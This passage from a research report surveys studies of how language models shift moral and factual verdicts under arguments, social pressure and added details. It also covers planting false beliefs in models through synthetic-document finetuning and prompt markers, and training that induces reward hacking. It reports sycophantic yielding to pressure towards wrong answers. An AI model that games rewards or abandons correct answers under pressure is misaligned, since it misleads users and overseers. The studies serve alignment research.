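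David Enoch raised a more basic objection to theories of this kind in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose someone proves to a paperclip maximiser that it is a defective agent. It can answer that it doesn't care about being a good agent and is content to be a "shmagent", something just like an agent but without that standard. Smith's appeal to self-control doesn't answer this objection, because self-control only moves an agent that already tends to do what it believes it has most reason to do. That tendency is close to the de dicto motivation that the maximiser lacks.

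So Smith's argument would be most useful to a machine whose designers had given it the goal of acting on the best reasons. That machine would learn from the argument that it should help people and leave them free, but not how much risk to take on their behalf or how many new people to create. The desire to help and the desire not to interfere often conflict, and Smith accepts that his argument leaves their content and weights "extremely vague". He thinks that further philosophy might make them more precise, but that societies will probably always need to agree on rules for the rest.

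## How current language models respond to new facts and moral arguments

Nobody can present Smith's argument to a superintelligence yet, but researchers can measure how language models' answers change when people give them facts and moral arguments. A deployed model resembles an agent with frozen values in one respect. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and ordinary use does not change them. A new fact about lobsters from a user can therefore affect the model's answers only through the text of the conversation.

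But fixed weights don't guarantee fixed values, and nobody has shown that these models have a stable set of terminal values. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers sent models from four developers more than 300,000 queries that made values conflict, and each model had its own pattern of priorities, which suggests the priorities aren't just chance. Yet small changes in wording can change a verdict. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested five models on about 16 moral dilemmas, each in its original wording and two rewordings. A model's most likely answer was the same for all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, though its leanings across the whole set stayed similar. So when a model's verdict changes after it is given a new fact, an experimenter has to check that the verdict would not have changed without the fact.

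### Moral arguments near and far

In their main experiment, Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 dilemmas, including trolley problems and questions about how severely to punish someone. The models ranged from GPT-4o and the small Qwen-2.5 to GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefers option A) to 7 (strongly prefers option B). The researchers then presented the dilemma again, reminded the model of its answer, and argued for a position on the other side of the scale, one to six points away. They measured what fraction of that distance the model's average answer moved.

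Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 46% of the way towards the position an argument supported when that position was one or two points from its own answer, but only 12% of the way when it was four or more points away. From an answer of 3, it would move about 0.9 of a point towards an argument for 5 and about 0.5 towards an argument for 7. The percentage fell from 47% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and from 31% to 7% for GPT-4o. Five of the eight models showed a statistically significant drop. Qwen-2.5 moved by about the same proportion at every distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by a larger proportion when the position was further away.

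Argument quality does not fully explain the effect of distance. Another model rated all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without knowing the distances, and controlling for its ratings changed the size of the effect by at most 19%. A coherent agent may still be right to discount a view it considers very unlikely. But if models generally respond this way, an argument will remove a smaller share of a model's error when the model is further from the correct view.

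Wang and Koch then tried the same procedure on 17 factual questions with four of the models. Distance made no significant difference for three of them, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment, but the evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because 17 questions are few. They also used only questions that all four models already answered correctly, and every argument was for the wrong side. The test shows that models mostly keep their correct answers when given arguments against them, but not how they respond to a true correction.

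Another experiment casts more doubt on whether these models have settled moral views. The researchers told a model that a position it had not favoured was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o switched to the position 91% of the time when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%, so newer models seem much less suggestible. When the researchers then argued for the model's original answer, seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%.

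### Pressure towards right and wrong answers

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models yield more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one. They used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as correct. After a model answered, they asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured one of the options but giving no reasons.

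The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is how often a model corrects a wrong answer when pushed towards the right one. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is how often it abandons a right answer when pushed towards the wrong one. Compliance asymmetry (A) is BCR divided by HCR. A model with A = 2 is twice as likely to accept a correction as a mistake, and a model with A = 1 is equally likely to accept either. The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama models, two Qwen3 models and one from Mistral.

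| Model | Factual BCR | Factual HCR | Factual A | Moral BCR | Moral HCR | Moral A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 6.4% | 3.26 | 15.3% | 13.1% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 33.4% | 1.43 | 62.4% | 68.2% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.3% | 26.6% | 0.85 | 39.7% | 36.0% | 1.12 |
| Average of all nine | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

The factual average of 1.58 overstates how discerning the models are, because it is the average of nine ratios and GPT-4o's 3.26 pulls it up. The average BCR divided by the average HCR is only 1.26, and three of the nine models yielded more often to pressure towards the wrong answer than towards the right one. Models that knew more of the facts were better at telling good pressure from bad. On moral questions, A stayed close to 1 for every model, regardless of how much the model knew.

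Chance-level agreement with the benchmark is a simpler possible explanation for what Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels and it gives way 37% of the time when somebody contradicts it, it will correct 37% of its "wrong" answers and abandon 37% of its "right" ones, so its A will be 1. This would happen even if the model had firm and sensible principles that differed from those behind the benchmark's labels. The moral result therefore doesn't show that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which is odd and may point to a problem with how the questions worked in this format.

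Two of Kim and Flanigan's other findings don't depend on the labels. When they told models to reason step by step first, the models gave way more often on moral questions, about 51% of the time in both directions. When they told models to judge independently of what others thought, the rates fell to 16% and 17%. They also examined 500 written chains of reasoning in which a model had yielded to misleading pressure. In 35% of the factual cases, the model reasoned its way to the right conclusion and then gave the wrong answer. In 82% of the moral cases, the pressure had shaped the reasoning itself. These models are old by now, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more thinking by itself corrects faulty reasoning.

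### Adding details that matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, came closer to supplying facts about the case, as opposed to expert opinion or arguments. They took 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing a gang's leader when that is the only way to save its hostages. They then wrote as many as three new versions of each. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family.

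Each of 22 models answered each original dilemma and each new version 60 times, which gave an estimate of how likely it was to choose to break the rule. The contextual preference shift is the difference in that probability between the original and a new version. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Spelling out the benefits moved the models most on average. Among 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect (12 points) and benefits the smallest (8 points). Some models agreed with people about the original dilemmas but not about how much a change should matter.

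Only the third version reliably changes a fact. The hostages' lives were already at stake in the original, so the first version mostly draws attention to something the model could have worked out. The second resembles the picture of a mansion that made Americans want a higher estate tax. The experiment also can't show whether any shift was an improvement. A model that values everyone's life equally should ignore being told that the hostages are its family, but one that believes in special duties to relatives should not. Sauter and Schirmer did not ask the models which principle they held.

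They did find that they could make models more or less sensitive to such details by altering internal activity as the models answered. The facts in the dilemma stayed the same, but the strength of the response changed, as it would if someone adjusted the response weight in the regulator model.

Two other projects address parts of the problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took stories in which a narrator describes a conflict and added appeals to them. Models tended to blame narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves or tried to justify themselves. Such additions mix new evidence with rhetoric. For example, "I always do this" is both a confession and a fact about the narrator's past. *BayesBench* (2026) gives models evidence over several turns and has a scale for how much a detail matters. A detail scores 5 if it could reverse the verdict by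 itself, such as "He asked me to throw away his old guitar and I did it". "It was a twenty-minute drive" scores 2.

### What models know about animals and how they judge them

A model could describe the evidence that pigs suffer and still give pigs no weight, just as the cook who cared only about human suffering could do with crabs. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport" and asked separately whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% speciesist but only 34% wrong. The models condemned using animals for fur 49% of the time and for meat 28%. More capable models did not consistently condemn more.

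Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the problem is "evaluative rather than epistemic", which this report would call a value error. Their test doesn't quite establish this. To recognise a speciesist remark, a model has to know what "speciesist" means but not what the animal feels, and the study did not compare each model's verdicts with its beliefs about the same animals. Every statement in the test was also speciesist, so a model that always gave that label would have scored 100%.

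In another test, researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along without objecting in 59% of cases for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs and dogs don't differ nearly that much in their capacity to suffer, so the models seem to have followed Western custom. The models' stated attitudes also didn't match their choices. On a questionnaire where higher scores mean more speciesism, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans average about 3.6. Yet in a scenario where only one of two sinking boats could be rescued, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults have.

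In another set of dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is medicine for only one. The researchers told the models that both could suffer equally and varied how intelligent each was. When the two were equally intelligent, all seven models were indifferent, while people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven models saved it. Here a stated fact about an animal did change the verdict. However, Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that the models may have responded to whichever feature the question emphasised. Nobody tested this by emphasising an irrelevant feature.

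Newer benchmarks try to separate knowledge from judgment more carefully. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) asks a model to choose between two answers that both acknowledge an animal's welfare, but only one of which concludes in the animal's favour, so knowing that the animal might suffer is not enough to score well. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) objects that earlier benchmarks score only what models write, which may not predict what they do when they can book tickets or place orders. *HarvestBench* (2026) is designed to measure whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. If an agent would pay one coin to spare an animal, and five once it learned that the animal feels pain, the difference would show how much weight it gives that fact.

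### Changing a belief by training

Developers can also change what a model believes by training it further. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the target model then believes the claim by checking whether it applies the claim in related contexts, defends it when challenged and represents it internally as it represents things it knows. The model often passed these checks, but not always. The paper also reports that the documents worked better when they were consistent and stated the claim directly, and that looking realistic mattered much less.

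Training a model on documents about a factual question looks like a way to change its beliefs without changing its values. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report a preliminary experiment of roughly this kind. The documents discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works, but they contained no examples of it. Training on them made reward hacking more common or less common, depending on the documents.

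However, it is doubtful that the values stayed the same. A person who learns that people like her often cheat has a reason to expect temptation, not a reason to cheat. A language model may treat a description of Claude as a description of the character it is supposed to be, so a belief about itself could work as an instruction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a result that fits this explanation. They trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's account of how its model should behave, and then gave them identical training in good conduct. The models could end up with different values depending on which Spec the documents had discussed.

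Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training models this way on a single false claim also made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones. To avoid training a new model for every claim, they tried to teach one small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. For example, the prompt might state that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user might then ask for a travel plan for Canada's capital.

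An answer counted as a success if it acted on the claim in the prompt without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. After training on 100 other claims, the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. The original model often acted on the claim but attributed it to the prompt. This is a problem for any experiment that only puts a fact in a prompt, because a model that says "according to the information provided" may be following the prompt without believing the fact.

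Sutradhar and Roger also estimated which words the model's internal activity pointed towards as it answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model repeated a false claim, but in the trained model they came up no more than for true claims. Yet the trained model gave up its claims more easily under questioning than models trained on a single claim did. Sutradhar and Roger decline to say that a model believes claims about its own situation, because behaviour alone can't settle whether it does.

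Their test questions concern matters such as travel plans, software bugs and rough estimates, not moral verdicts. Researchers could use the same method to convince a model that shrimps feel nothing and then ask it about shrimp farming. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) is a crude version of the reverse experiment, which changes the moral judgment and leaves the facts alone. Ripa and Davies edited mainly GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, to output, for instance, that cheating in an exam shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". But cheating can show both, and another of their edits, from saying that funding wildlife conservation protects biodiversity to saying that it protects tourism, changes a factual claim. Facts and values are hard to separate even for researchers who set out to edit only one of them.

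### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have given a model a true and morally relevant fact, kept its stated principles constant, and measured how its verdict changed. Sauter and Schirmer come closest.

Such an experiment might use a newly studied crustacean. Suppose a model says that causing avoidable suffering is wrong but doubts that the animal feels anything. On a scale where 7 means seriously wrong, it rates boiling the animal alive at 2 and boiling an animal it believes feels pain at 6. The researchers then give it good evidence that the crustacean feels pain, and ask again what it believes about the animal, whether it still holds the principle and how wrong it is to boil the animal alive. If the model now believes the crustacean feels pain and still holds the principle, its rating should rise by about four points. A rise of only one point would mean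 that the model responds a quarter as strongly as its principle implies. Other copies of the model would receive an irrelevant fact about the animal, or an emotional appeal with no new information, to show how much of the change comes from being contradicted or moved.

A practical difficulty is that most of the true facts that might change a model's moral judgments are already in its training data. New facts would have to be more recent than that data, but Sutradhar and Roger found that models were especially likely to attribute claims about recent events to the prompt instead of treating them as knowledge.

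The experiment would measure how well a model applies its own principles, whereas the response weight depends on the correct values. For example, a model whose stated principle covered only human suffering could learn that the crustacean feels pain, leave its rating at 2 and still get a perfect score.
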